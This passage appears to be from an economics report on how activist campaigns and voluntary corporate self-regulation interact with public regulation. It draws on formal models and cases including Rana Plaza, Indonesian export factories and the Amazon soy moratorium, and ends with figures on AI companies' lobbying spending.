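An active regulator would impose a rule at once if the company could not restrict itself. When the company can, the regulator has a reason to wait, because voluntary restrictions might save the cost of a public rule. The company takes advantage of this by delaying, and activists wait for a change that the regulator would otherwise have imposed immediately.

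| | No active regulator | Active regulator |
|---|---|---|
| If the company cannot self-regulate | No restriction | Immediate public rule |
| If the company can self-regulate | A restriction is possible, perhaps after a boycott | A restriction comes later, from the company or the regulator |
| Effect of this ability on activists | Better off | Worse off |
| Effect of this ability on the company | Worse off | Better off |
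| What a boycott makes more likely | Self-regulation | A public rule |

An invented example shows how long the delay can be. Suppose a restriction is worth 10 a year to the regulator, but imposing it as a public rule costs the regulator 2 a year. The company would lose 6 a year by restricting itself and 9 a year under a public rule. If the company were sure to act soon, the regulator would wait, but if the regulator were sure to wait, the company would do nothing. So in equilibrium both act at unpredictable times, each just likely enough to act that the other is willing to wait. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, Egorov and Harstad's formulas imply that the restriction takes 3.3 years on average to arrive and is a public rule in a third of cases.

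The delay cancels out the savings the regulator hoped for, so it does no better by waiting than by imposing the rule at once. The company gains because its expected cost is equivalent to 6 a year instead of 9. The activists get about 86 per cent of what an immediate rule would have been worth to them.

If a public rule cost the regulator 4 a year instead of 2, the average wait would rise to 5.7 years, and the share of restrictions that were public rules would rise from 33 to 57 per cent. Public rules would become more common despite their higher cost because the company, knowing that the regulator is reluctant to act, would be slower to restrict itself, and the regulator would have to step in more often.

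The published article, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), also concludes that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

### Boycotts with and without a regulator

Egorov and Harstad model a boycott as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose while it lasts and each hopes the other will give up. They find that a drawn-out boycott is less likely to succeed when activists care more about the issue. Determined activists will continue even if the company is unlikely to concede soon, so the company can hold out longer. The Rainforest Action Network, for example, cared deeply about its cause but was almost ready to give up on Citigroup after years of campaigning. Then the bank's dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, damaged the bank's reputation and gave it a reason to settle.

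Where a regulator exists, activists boycott because a public rule is more likely during a boycott than at other times. Egorov and Harstad's example is Nestlé, which activists boycotted for years over its marketing of infant formula. The company made no credible voluntary change, but in 2003 India effectively banned it from promoting breast-milk substitutes and feeding bottles.

In their model, the regulator acts more often during a boycott only because activists would otherwise have no reason to continue it. This explanation is weak because the regulator doesn't care about the boycott and is indifferent about when to act. A regulator who dislikes conflict, as in Daubanes and Rochet's extension, has a more convincing motive.

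The Nestlé case also conflicts with the model's assumption that a company can never take back a concession. According to an earlier version of the paper (Egorov and Harstad 2013), also titled *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Nestlé occasionally made minor concessions and later went back on them. If a company can do this, a regulator who waits for self-regulation may lose time and then see the concession withdrawn.

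### Which case a captured regulator resembles

Egorov and Harstad assume that the regulator always gains from restricting the company, even after administrative costs. If a regulator is so captured that it would rather leave the company alone, the company faces no more threat of regulation than if there were no regulator. Self-regulation under pressure then benefits activists without displacing a public rule, because the regulator would not have imposed one.

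Suppose lobbying only partly captures the regulator in the example, reducing the value it places on a restriction from 10 to 4. The regulator would still act eventually, but the average wait would double from 3.3 to 6.7 years. The regulator would stop mattering only if that value fell below 2, the cost of a public rule to the regulator. A biased but still active regulator therefore gives the company the most room for delay.

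A captured agency is also rarely the only authority that could act. The ban that followed the Brent Spar dispute, for example, came from the OSPAR countries jointly, not from the British regulator. If a parliament or an international body might still impose a rule, a concession can help the company delay it, even when the company's own regulator poses no threat.

Milton Friedman argued that a democratic government should set the rules and that companies should simply pursue profit within them. That division of labour works badly if companies also influence the rules. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, corporate social responsibility can raise or lower social welfare, depending on the costs of political capture.

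Egorov and Harstad leave lobbying for later research. They also assume that self-regulation benefits activists as much as a public rule would, so in their model a concession can delay protection but never weaken it.

### Doing just enough to prevent a law

In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, the concession is often weaker than the law it replaces. Companies first decide how much to reduce their pollution voluntarily. Citizens see the reduction and decide whether to organize. If they do, they and the companies lobby over how much further the law should go. Organizing takes effort because citizens have to learn how the pollution affects them, find one another and agree on what to demand. Companies can therefore reduce pollution by less than a law would require and still persuade citizens not to organize.

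Suppose, again with invented numbers, that citizens could obtain a law cutting pollution by 50 units, each worth 1 to them. Organizing and lobbying would cost them 20, so their net gain would be 30. A voluntary cut of 30 would not stop them, because they could keep that cut and lobby for more. Suppose every 10 units of voluntary cuts raise the total cut they could achieve by 1.5 and reduce their lobbying costs by 1. The company then has to cut 40 units. At that point, fighting for a law would bring citizens a total cut of 56 at a cost of 16, a net gain of 40, which is the same as they would get by accepting the voluntary cut without lobbying.

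Citizens gain 40 from this voluntary cut, compared with the 30 they would have gained by fighting for a law from the start. The company is also better off, because it cuts 40 units instead of 50 and avoids the cost of lobbying. But pollution is higher than it would have been under the law.

The outcome depends on how much it costs citizens to get a law. The next table assumes that lobbying would cost the company as much as two units of cuts, so it would accept a voluntary cut of at most 52:

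| Citizens' cost of getting a law | Voluntary cut | Citizens' net gain | Net gain if they had fought from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 or less |
| 35 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 12 | 51 | 51 | 38 |
| 10 | 0 (the company fights the law) | 40 | 40 |

Making it easier for citizens to organize usually helps them, but a subsidy that reduced their organizing cost from 12 to 10 would lower their gain from 51 to 40, because satisfying them would become so expensive that the company would prefer to fight. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn governments against automatically funding consumer groups. That warning applies only near the point where companies stop offering concessions. For example, a subsidy that reduced the cost from 50 to 20 would raise citizens' gain from nothing to 40.

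The favourable result requires that a voluntary cut doesn't weaken citizens' ability to get a law. If each unit of voluntary cuts reduced citizens' net gain from fighting for one by one unit, perhaps because legislators thought the problem was solved, a voluntary cut of 15 would be enough to stop them from fighting, and they would end up with 15 instead of 30. The model also assumes that the cut is binding, so companies cannot reverse it once citizens have lost interest.

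Even when citizens gain from a company's concessions, they are better off only compared with the law that lobbying would have produced. Maxwell and colleagues show that this law would be too weak, because citizens are numerous and each leaves the lobbying to others. The model includes only consumers who could organize, so it leaves out people abroad or in later generations who suffer from the pollution but cannot take part.

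### Evidence from toxic chemicals

American companies have had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals since 1987, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published the data in June 1989. Publication made it much easier for citizens to find out about pollution. Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 of these chemicals, which they describe as unregulated at the time. Releases of the 17 fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992.

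The economists measured the threat of a law by the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per head in each state. States with more members had significantly lower releases per dollar of industrial output. Because people who dislike pollution may move to cleaner states, they based this comparison on the membership predicted by a state's education level, voting record and other characteristics. Releases per dollar also fell faster in states with more members. The published version, *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), likewise concludes that the threat of regulation led companies to reduce their releases.

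It is hard to separate the effect of this threat from that of other pressures. Members of environmental groups may lobby for a law, but they may also boycott a polluter or complain to its managers. Investors could also have put pressure on companies. Maxwell and colleagues cite a study that found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the data came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. The figures therefore provide stronger support for the general claim that outside pressure reduced pollution than for the specific claim that companies were trying to forestall a law.

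In 1991 the EPA also started 33/50, a voluntary programme for the same 17 chemicals. It asked companies to cut their releases from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, with no penalty for failure. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42 per cent from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22 per cent. But the target period began three years before the programme, and critics accused the EPA of overstating its results.

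More than 1,200 companies joined the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme to cut toxic pollution. Innes and Sam (2008) found that the programme reduced pollution and that participants received less scrutiny from regulators. They also found that companies were more likely to join if they operated in states with larger environmentalist constituencies. Voluntary action can therefore replace enforcement of existing rules as well as adoption of new ones. Regulators could use the time saved to inspect worse polluters, but captured ones might use the programme as an excuse for leniency.

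A voluntary programme has not necessarily displaced a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may use such programmes as a weak substitute for an environmental tax that political opposition has already made impossible. In that case, abandoning the programme would leave the public with neither the programme nor the tax.

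### Voters who leave the work to activists

A concession may also weaken the law by changing how people vote. Calveras, Ganuza and Llobet (2007), in *Regulation, Corporate Social Responsibility and Activism*, divide consumers into those who consider the harm a product does to others and those who don't. Companies sell cleaner products to the first group. If the second group is a majority, its members may then vote for weaker rules and rely on the first group to reduce the harm.

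Suppose 100 people each buy one unit of a product. The clean version costs 4 more than the dirty one, and each dirty unit sold does harm of 0.06 to every person. If nobody buys the clean version voluntarily, everyone suffers harm of 6, so all 100 would gain from a ban on the dirty version, even though each would pay 4 more.

Now suppose 40 people buy the clean version anyway. The remaining 60 dirty units do harm of 3.6 to each person. The ban would make the other 60 people pay 4 each to avoid that harm, so they vote against it and win. Because 40 people behaved responsibly, society has 60 dirty units instead of none.

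More activism does not always have this effect. If only 20 people bought the clean version, the harm would be 4.8 and the majority would still want the ban. If 60 people did, they could pass the ban themselves. In this example, the ban fails only when there are between 34 and 50 conscious consumers. This is consistent with an earlier version by Calveras, Ganuza and Llobet (2005), *Regulation and opportunism*, whose subtitle is about how much activism society needs.

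The argument applies better to ethical shopping than to campaigns like the one against Shell. If a company only adds a cleaner product to its range, indifferent customers can keep buying the cheap one. If activists force the company to change everything it sells, those customers pay for the change too and have less to gain from a weak law. The argument also assumes that the government does what voters want. If the industry has captured the government, voters who lose interest in a rule may be giving up one they would never have obtained.

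### Turning a company into an ally of the law

Concessions can also build support for public rules, according to a 2013 paper by Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant that Egorov and Harstad summarize. Activists force individual companies to change their conduct so that these companies will lobby differently later. A company that has had to reduce its own emissions will want its competitors to do the same, so it may support a law it would previously have opposed.

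In a hypothetical industry of five equal companies, a proposed law would cost each company 10, so together they would spend up to 50 to stop it. Activists then pick one company and force it to meet the proposed standard. Its costs rise by 10, and its competitors can undercut it. The law would now add nothing to this company's costs, but it would raise its competitors' costs and might win the company back sales worth 3. The other four companies would spend up to 40 against the law, and this company would spend up to 3 in favour of it. If activists won over a second company on the same terms, the figures would be 30 and 6.

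In Daubanes and Rochet's model, activists can only deter a company from lobbying, whereas here the company keeps an interest in the law but switches from opposing it to supporting it. This helps activists with a limited budget, who may be able to afford to force one company to change but not a whole industry, because the law then deals with the other companies.

However, the company may not change sides if it can quietly reverse its concession, because returning to its old conduct would save it 10, while the law would bring in only 3. The company gains from the law only if it has competitors that sell to the same customers and haven't made the change. Even then, it may support only a law that requires what it has already done. If activists later want a stricter standard, the company may oppose them as firmly as its competitors do.

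### What experiments have found

Experiments can test whether a concession reduces public support for a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how American voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists.

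Relatively modest company programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, even though activists and officials know more about policy than most voters do. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In a 2019 article for Stanford Graduate School of Business, Malhotra explained that companies may want to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves and that burdensome rules are unnecessary.

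These results cast doubt on a condition of Maxwell and colleagues' favourable conclusion. In their model, citizens stop demanding a law because they have received enough that fighting for more is not worthwhile. In the experiments, the programme itself reduced demand for a stricter law, so companies might be able to satisfy people with less. Maxwell and colleagues report a similar case, in which Union Carbide used the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

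The results also weaken their argument for letting companies coordinate on voluntary standards. Coordination stops companies from leaving the expense to their competitors, which makes larger voluntary cuts possible. But if an industry-wide programme is also the most effective way to reduce support for a law, companies may use coordination to get away with smaller cuts.

Two experiments in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that announcing a change in corporate practice could instead increase public support for a law requiring that practice, although the effect differed with people's political orientation. The researchers had considered that the announcement might either convince people that companies were handling the problem or alert them to a problem that needed a law.

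The two sets of results may be compatible because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues studied support for rules much stricter than what companies had volunteered, while the other experiments measured support for making existing good practice compulsory. A concession could make people less willing to demand more from the companies that made it, but more willing to hold other companies to the same standard. That would fit Lyon and Salant's mechanism, in which a concession creates support for a law that imposes the same standard on competitors.

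Experiments of this kind measure what people say they want, usually soon after they learn about a company's action. A law takes years to pass, and in that time companies may break their promises or activists may expose a weak programme. The experiments therefore show that concessions can change the demand for a law, but they provide little evidence of how many laws concessions have prevented.

### When a campaign helps or hinders a law

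Even a small change in the chance of a law can outweigh a campaign's direct benefits. In the running example from Daubanes and Rochet's model, activists raise welfare only from 24 to about 26 when i is 10, because lobbying continues. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a reform that would stop the lobbying and raise welfare to 56. If campaigns don't affect that chance, they add about 1.3 to expected welfare. If concessions reduce the chance by more than about 4 percentage points, the campaigns do more harm than good. If campaigns raise the chance by 10 points, they add about 4.3.

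When i is 25, activists deter lobbying and welfare is already 56, so losing the reform would do no harm. Displacing a law is therefore most dangerous where activism achieves little by itself, which in this model is where companies can influence regulators most cheaply.

Company concessions can displace a law only if it has a real chance of passing. In a 2014 model by David Baron, which Egorov and Harstad describe, a company meets the government's demands up to the point where an attempt at further regulation would end in deadlock. It may then concede more to prevent an activist campaign, and these extra concessions add to what the law could have achieved. Capture can make such a deadlock more likely, but a scandal or an election can end it. A modest industry-wide programme may then obstruct a law that has become possible.

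Activists can influence which of these outcomes occurs. If they settle with a trade association for a modest standard and move on to another issue, they risk helping the industry delay or avoid a stricter law. If they force one large company to adopt a standard that legislators could apply to its competitors, that company is more likely to support such a law. Lobbying governments during the campaign, as Greenpeace did over the Brent Spar, helps keep legislation under consideration.

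A group can also demand that a company support the law, because a company may accept a stricter standard for itself and still pay its trade association to oppose applying that standard to everyone.

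## What campaigns achieved where public enforcement was weak

Public enforcement was weak in Indonesia in the 1990s, in Bangladesh before 2013 and in parts of the Brazilian Amazon, so there was less public protection for concessions won from companies to displace. Campaigners pressured the international companies that bought goods from these places. Researchers have measured the effects in all three by comparing factories or forests that the campaigns reached with others that they did not.

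Daubanes and Rochet's theory concerns expert regulators whom the industry has influenced, so it fits some of these cases better than others. An inspectorate with too few engineers also lets dangerous projects through. Private inspectors might improve it, but making influence more expensive for the industry would not.

### Indonesian export factories in the 1990s

During the 1990s, activists campaigned against low pay and poor conditions in the Asian factories that supplied well-known shoe and clothing brands. Indonesian factories made products for Nike, Reebok and Adidas. Indonesia's government raised the minimum wage during the decade, but under President Suharto it recognized only one trade union federation, which left workers with little power to enforce their rights.

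*Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wage growth before and after the campaigns began, both at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions and industries that activists targeted and at firms elsewhere. Real wages rose sharply at the targeted firms, and the paper found no significant effect on employment. But profits and investment fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close.

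In an earlier paper, *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, Harrison and Scorse (2004) estimated that unskilled workers' real wages rose by 50 per cent at targeted plants. This was the combined effect of the campaigns and the higher minimum wage, so only part of the gain can be attributed to the activists.

The minimum wage, unlike the campaigns, applied to every firm in the country. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the conditions of workers?*, used factory data from 1990 to 1996 to estimate that it reduced unskilled employment in manufacturing by as much as 10 percentage points. The campaigns caused no significant job losses in textiles, footwear and clothing. One likely reason is that the minimum wage also raised costs for firms that could barely pay, whereas activists targeted exporters with profits to lose.

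Growing demand for Indonesian shoes and clothes helped too, as the 2005 article acknowledges. The more cautious 2004 paper found that surviving plants made up for the jobs lost in closures, but concluded that activism probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia. The data end a year before the Asian financial crisis of 1997, so they don't show whether the gains would have survived a slump.

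Indonesia shows that private pressure can raise pay where public protection is weak, but it is not clear evidence about captured regulators, because wage figures are not enough to tell why the state protected workers so poorly. The government might have deliberately ignored abuses to keep foreign manufacturers, but wages would have been much the same if it had too few inspectors.

### Bangladesh before and after Rana Plaza

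In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing 1,134 workers and injuring about 2,500, according to Open Society Foundations' *What's Changed (and What Hasn't) Since the Rana Plaza Nightmare*. The owners had permission for commercial use but had illegally converted the building to hold more factories. After large cracks appeared, the building's other workers left, but the garment workers had to go back in.

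Bangladesh already had laws on building and fire safety. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, describe them as vague and weakly enforced. The authorities lacked technical expertise and announced factory visits in advance. If they found violations, they had up to three years to return.

Inspectors' lack of expertise is a problem of capacity, but announcing visits in advance is a choice that suits employers. Open Society Foundations also describes an alliance between the state and local employers that crushed workers' attempts to organize. Garments made up about 80 per cent of the country's exports, so the government had its own reasons to keep the factories running. Enforcement was probably weak because of both capture and incapacity, and better-trained inspectors alone might not have been enough to fix it.

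After the Rana Plaza collapse, foreign buyers set up two inspection schemes. Most European brands joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement with trade unions that committed the brands to five years of safety audits and repairs at their suppliers. It had 220 signatories, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. Most North American brands joined the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had similar goals but weaker binding commitments, including on paying for repairs.

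Together, the Accord, the Alliance and the parallel government programme had most of the export factories assessed. In a survey of workers at Accord and Alliance factories, reported by LSE, 96 per cent said they felt safe, 90 per cent had received health and safety training, and 90 per cent said they could refuse to enter a building that seemed unsafe, a right that might have saved many lives at Rana Plaza.

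The survey figures combine the two schemes, so they do not show whether the Accord's binding contract produced safer factories than the Alliance's looser promises. The argument for the contract is based on its design, which meant that a brand could not easily leave if it lost interest after a year or two. The factories in both schemes supplied large foreign buyers and may have been safer than others to begin with.

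### What the reforms did to pay and hours

Bossavie and colleagues measured the effect on garment workers as a whole, using six rounds of Bangladesh's Labour Force Survey from 2003 to 2016. They compared garment workers with a synthetic control group, a weighted mix of other industries whose wages and conditions had followed a similar path before the collapse. Their index of working conditions, which covers health, safety and benefits other than pay, improved by 0.45 standard deviations.

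Women's wages rose by about 20 per cent relative to the control group in 2013, showed no difference in 2015, and by 2016 had fallen 20 to 25 per cent below it (the paper gives both figures). By then women were also working 3.4 hours a week more than women in the control industries and were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract. The economists regard the contract results as only suggestive, because the industries had not followed the same trend before 2013. Men's wages changed little after 2013.

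The likely cause is that factories had to pay for most of the repairs themselves while buyers kept pushing prices down. Most factories borrowed the money. The Accord didn't create a fund to help them until 2017, and it held just $1.4 million, according to the Accountability Research Center (2023). Some factories raised workers' production targets to recover the expense, and others closed. The women who sewed the clothes therefore seem to have borne part of the cost of safety, even though foreign brands had accepted responsibility for it.

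These estimates cover everything that changed after the collapse, not just the two schemes. The government raised the minimum garment wage from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month in December 2013, after workers had demanded far more. Buyers also became more reluctant to use subcontractors. Bossavie and colleagues do not say whether workers were better off overall, because they could not measure how much pay workers would give up for a safer building.

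Daubanes and Rochet's model does not cover this kind of side effect. In Bangladesh, the campaign was meant to protect the company's own employees, so an employer could recover some of the cost of safety improvements by paying them less.

The arrangement has lasted, but in a weaker form. In 2019 the Accord's work passed to a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, whose board also includes local manufacturers. Workers' representatives held half the seats on the Accord's steering committee, but they hold only a third of those on the council's board. Unions and brands have since negotiated an International Accord so that workers can take legal action over unresolved complaints.

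### The Amazon soy moratorium

In the early 2000s, farmers in the Brazilian Amazon planted soy on a large scale, nearly a third of it on land taken directly from forest. Brazil's Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80 per cent of their property, but many did not comply. A government satellite programme called PRODES recorded the clearing every year, so lack of information was not the main problem. The government began a major plan against deforestation in 2004, and the rate of clearing started to fall before any company acted.

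In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of deforestation. By July two trade associations, whose members handled 90 per cent of the soy grown in the Amazon, had announced that they would not buy soy from newly cleared land. They meant the ban to last two years, but kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. The cut-off date for clearing later moved from July 2006 to July 2008 to match the revised Forest Code.

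A working group of traders, NGOs and government agencies monitored the ban. Each year it commissioned maps of soy fields and compared them with PRODES data to find fields planted on recently cleared land. It identified the farms with the help of a public land registry and field visits, and traders checked their suppliers against the resulting list.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, estimated how much of the fall in deforestation came from the moratorium. Before 2006, farmers and others cleared about 3.2 per cent a year of the forest suitable for soy in the Amazon part of the study area, and 2.7 per cent in the neighbouring part of the Cerrado, a savanna region the moratorium did not cover. Between 2006 and 2016 the Amazon rate fell to 1.1 per cent, slightly below the Cerrado rate. It fell by about 0.7 percentage points more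 than the Cerrado rate did.

A government crackdown throughout the Amazon could have had the same effect, so the researchers repeated the comparison on land unsuitable for soy, where the trends in the two regions did not differ significantly. Combining both comparisons, they attributed a reduction of 0.66 percentage points a year to the moratorium, with a margin of error of 0.32. By this estimate, deforestation on soy-suitable land was about 35 per cent lower than it would have been without the moratorium. That amounts to 1.8 million hectares of forest over ten years, though the true figure could be about 50 per cent lower or higher.

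The pact explains only a quarter of the total fall in deforestation on this land since 2002. Earlier research that the study cites credits public policies with a 54 per cent reduction in the Amazon. And the moratorium worked only where someone could trace soy to a particular farm, as the results for Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, show:

| Land in Mato Grosso | Change in annual deforestation (percentage points) |
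|---|---|
| Covered by the pact, but neither monitored nor registered | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Monitored by the working group only | −1.14 |
| In the public land registry only | −1.15 |
| Both monitored and registered | −1.53 |
| Registered, but outside the reach of the pact | +0.05 (not significant) |

Registration alone had no measurable effect, and neither did the threat of losing buyers where nobody was checking. Traders used the public registry to identify whom to refuse, and their refusal to buy gave it some force. The moratorium therefore added a penalty to the state's own information more than it replaced the state.

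Soy production in the Amazon still grew under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, mostly on land that others had cleared earlier, according to the Bren School's *Decade-long Amazon Soy Moratorium Brazil reduced deforestation*. The 2020 study found little evidence that the moratorium pushed clearing into the Cerrado. In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) cite later evidence that it may have shifted some clearing there, but they still consider it the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever adopted.

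### How the moratorium collapsed

Soy farmers had long objected that the pact was stricter than the law. A landowner who legally cleared part of the permitted 20 per cent after 2008 still could not sell soy from it to the main traders. AFP reported that farmers sued the traders for $200 million and lobbied against the agreement. They had their greatest success in state legislatures. Mato Grosso passed a law in 2024 that withdrew tax incentives from companies whose environmental standards exceeded legal requirements, and Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão adopted similar laws.

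The federal competition authority, CADE, brought a second challenge to the moratorium after a complaint from the agriculture committee of the lower house of Congress. The committee's president was a cattle rancher, and the four members described in Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy* all belonged to the pro-farming bloc. In August 2025, CADE began proceedings against about thirty companies and two trade associations and ordered them to suspend the moratorium, on the grounds that competitors were jointly setting conditions for buying soy. A federal court blocked the order within days.

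The tax law ended the moratorium before the competition case could. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and four days later the governor of Mato Grosso announced that Abiove, the main traders' association, and major traders were leaving the agreement. The head of the state's soy growers, citing state estimates, said in AP's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur* that the tax incentives were worth about 4 billion reais ($740 million) a year to the participating companies. By July no company remained on the moratorium's list of signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

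On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws penalizing it were constitutional. Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense, as AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) noted. CADE dismissed its case in September and closed it for good on 7 October without deciding whether the pact had harmed competition, according to Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026). The campaign group Mighty Earth urged companies to recommit, but at the end of November *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned. Companies may lawfully revive it, but the state laws would penalize them for doing so.

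Rausch and colleagues project that the end of the Amazon Soy Moratorium will cause 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of about 700,000 hectares. Two of the six researchers work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, environmental groups that both took part in the court case. The projection also builds on the 2020 estimate and does not test it independently.

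The growers' association Aprosoja Brasil disputed the projection, pointing out that deforestation alerts in the Amazon fell by 37.5 per cent between August 2025 and May 2026 (Bouças, 2026, *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*). But the traders were still part of the moratorium for the first five of those months, and farmers need time to clear land and prepare it for soy. The fall does suggest that federal enforcement can, for now, still reduce deforestation without the moratorium, but it is little guide to what will happen if a later government weakens that enforcement.

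### Monitoring and legal force

The three cases relied on very different arrangements:

| | Indonesia | Bangladesh | Brazilian soy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | No common system | Factory inspections for the buyers | Satellite data, land registry and field visits |
| Penalty | Bad publicity and lost orders | Lost orders, plus legal action against brands under the Accord | Loss of the main buyers |
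| Who was largely outside | Factories with no well-known customer | Unregistered subcontractors | Traders handling about a tenth of the crop |
| What weakened it | Some plants probably left | Workers lost seats on the governing body | States withdrew tax incentives |

In Bangladesh, private groups came closest to doing a regulator's technical work, because the buyers paid for expertise that the state lacked. In Brazil, the campaign depended on public satellite data that the state already collected. In the model's terms, this data kept opacity low, which made it easy to tell harmful soy from harmless soy. A government that wanted to protect farmers from such campaigns could therefore restrict the data. Rausch and colleagues report that farm lobbies have already advanced a bill to limit the use of satellite images in environmental enforcement.

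The soy traders had no binding contract like the Accord's, and they left as soon as staying became expensive. A contract might have kept them in for some years, at a cost of billions of reais, but it could not have stopped Brazilian states from changing their tax laws. Traders that expected those changes might never have signed.

### Companies without a brand to protect

Activists have the most power over companies whose customers know their names, so a campaign can improve the factories that deal directly with those companies and leave the most dangerous ones untouched. In Bangladesh many factories had no such direct contact. Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that 54 per cent of the country's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered subcontractors, where experts believe conditions are worse than in the main factories. The number of registered factories fell after Rana Plaza, but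 garment employment did not noticeably fall, so some of the work may have moved elsewhere in the industry.

Soy farmers and grain traders have no brands that shoppers recognize. Greenpeace succeeded because a few traders bought nearly all the soy, and their customers, such as European food companies, had reputations to protect. Once the traders agreed not to buy from farmers who cleared forest, those farmers had almost nobody to sell to.

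That coverage made the pact vulnerable under competition law, because rivals had to refuse the same suppliers. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in places covered by the moratorium and those in nearby places outside it, which counts against the claim that the traders used the pact to push prices down. But farmers with recently cleared land still lost access to their main buyers, as the agreement intended.

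If each trader made its own promise instead, the legal risk would be smaller, but so would the benefit. Committed buyers could take soy from old farmland while others bought the soy grown on newly cleared land, and a single farm could sell to both, so the total area cleared might hardly change. China, the largest buyer of Brazilian soy, could make a large difference by demanding the same standard as European companies do.

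### When the state penalizes a concession

Mato Grosso went further than the captured regulator in Daubanes and Rochet's theory by making it costly for companies to give in to activists. Suppose the state in the running example gives the company a tax break of 30 only if the company refuses to drop the project. The activists must now threaten an average loss of 130 instead of 100, which raises the cost of mobilizing from 40 to 52. With σ at 0.97, they would stop 42 per cent of bad projects instead of 50.

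Companies can more easily abandon a concession that must last for years than one that ends a project for good. Once Shell had dismantled the Brent Spar, it could not easily return to its plan to sink it, but grain traders decide every season which soy to buy. Activists therefore have to keep up the threat for as long as the state rewards companies for backing out. After twenty years, the tax incentives evidently mattered more to the traders than European customers' complaints.

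Whether this amounts to capture depends on what the public interest required. The farm lobby clearly influenced the legislators, and research on prices and available land suggests that the moratorium cost soy growers little. But state lawmakers answer to voters in a region that depends largely on farming, and they argued that a private agreement should not forbid what national law allows. The Supreme Court accepted that a state need not subsidize companies that impose such restrictions. People who consider the Forest Code a fair compromise will see an elected government resisting foreign pressure, but those who think it far too weak will see an industry using the state to protect its profits.

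Foreign governments can use trade measures to counter pressure against voluntary forest protection. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law among its grounds for a 25 per cent tariff on Brazil, arguing that such pressure gave Brazilian producers an unfair advantage. The European Union has passed a law against importing goods linked to deforestation, but has since weakened and delayed it.

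Rausch and colleagues propose that the federal government publish a list of properties with no deforestation since 2008, as a 2023 decree already allows it to do. Buyers could then refuse to buy from any other property without running a joint monitoring system. The traders prefer to rely on stricter enforcement of the Forest Code, and federal prosecutors have a separate scheme for this in the state of Pará. Stricter enforcement would address illegal clearing, but neither the state nor the market would protect the 9.1 million hectares of soy-suitable private forest that owners may still legally clear.

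## How far lobbying has shaped AI safety regulation

Brazilian soy growers used state legislatures to make a private agreement too expensive to keep, while companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly lobbied over public rules that do not exist yet. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires an agency to approve an AI model before its release. The companies' spending and access to officials are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that either changed a rule.

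### Lobbying budgets

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent the most among them in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The other figures below come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

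| Company | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | no figure |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | no figure |
| Nvidia | $3.9 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $3.5 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $2.2 million | $1.53 million |
| Meta | no figure | $5.9 million |

The third-quarter figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $5.8 million, not $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two under the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't obviously explain the $1.7 million gap. OpenAI and Anthropic were both already spending far more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than a year before.

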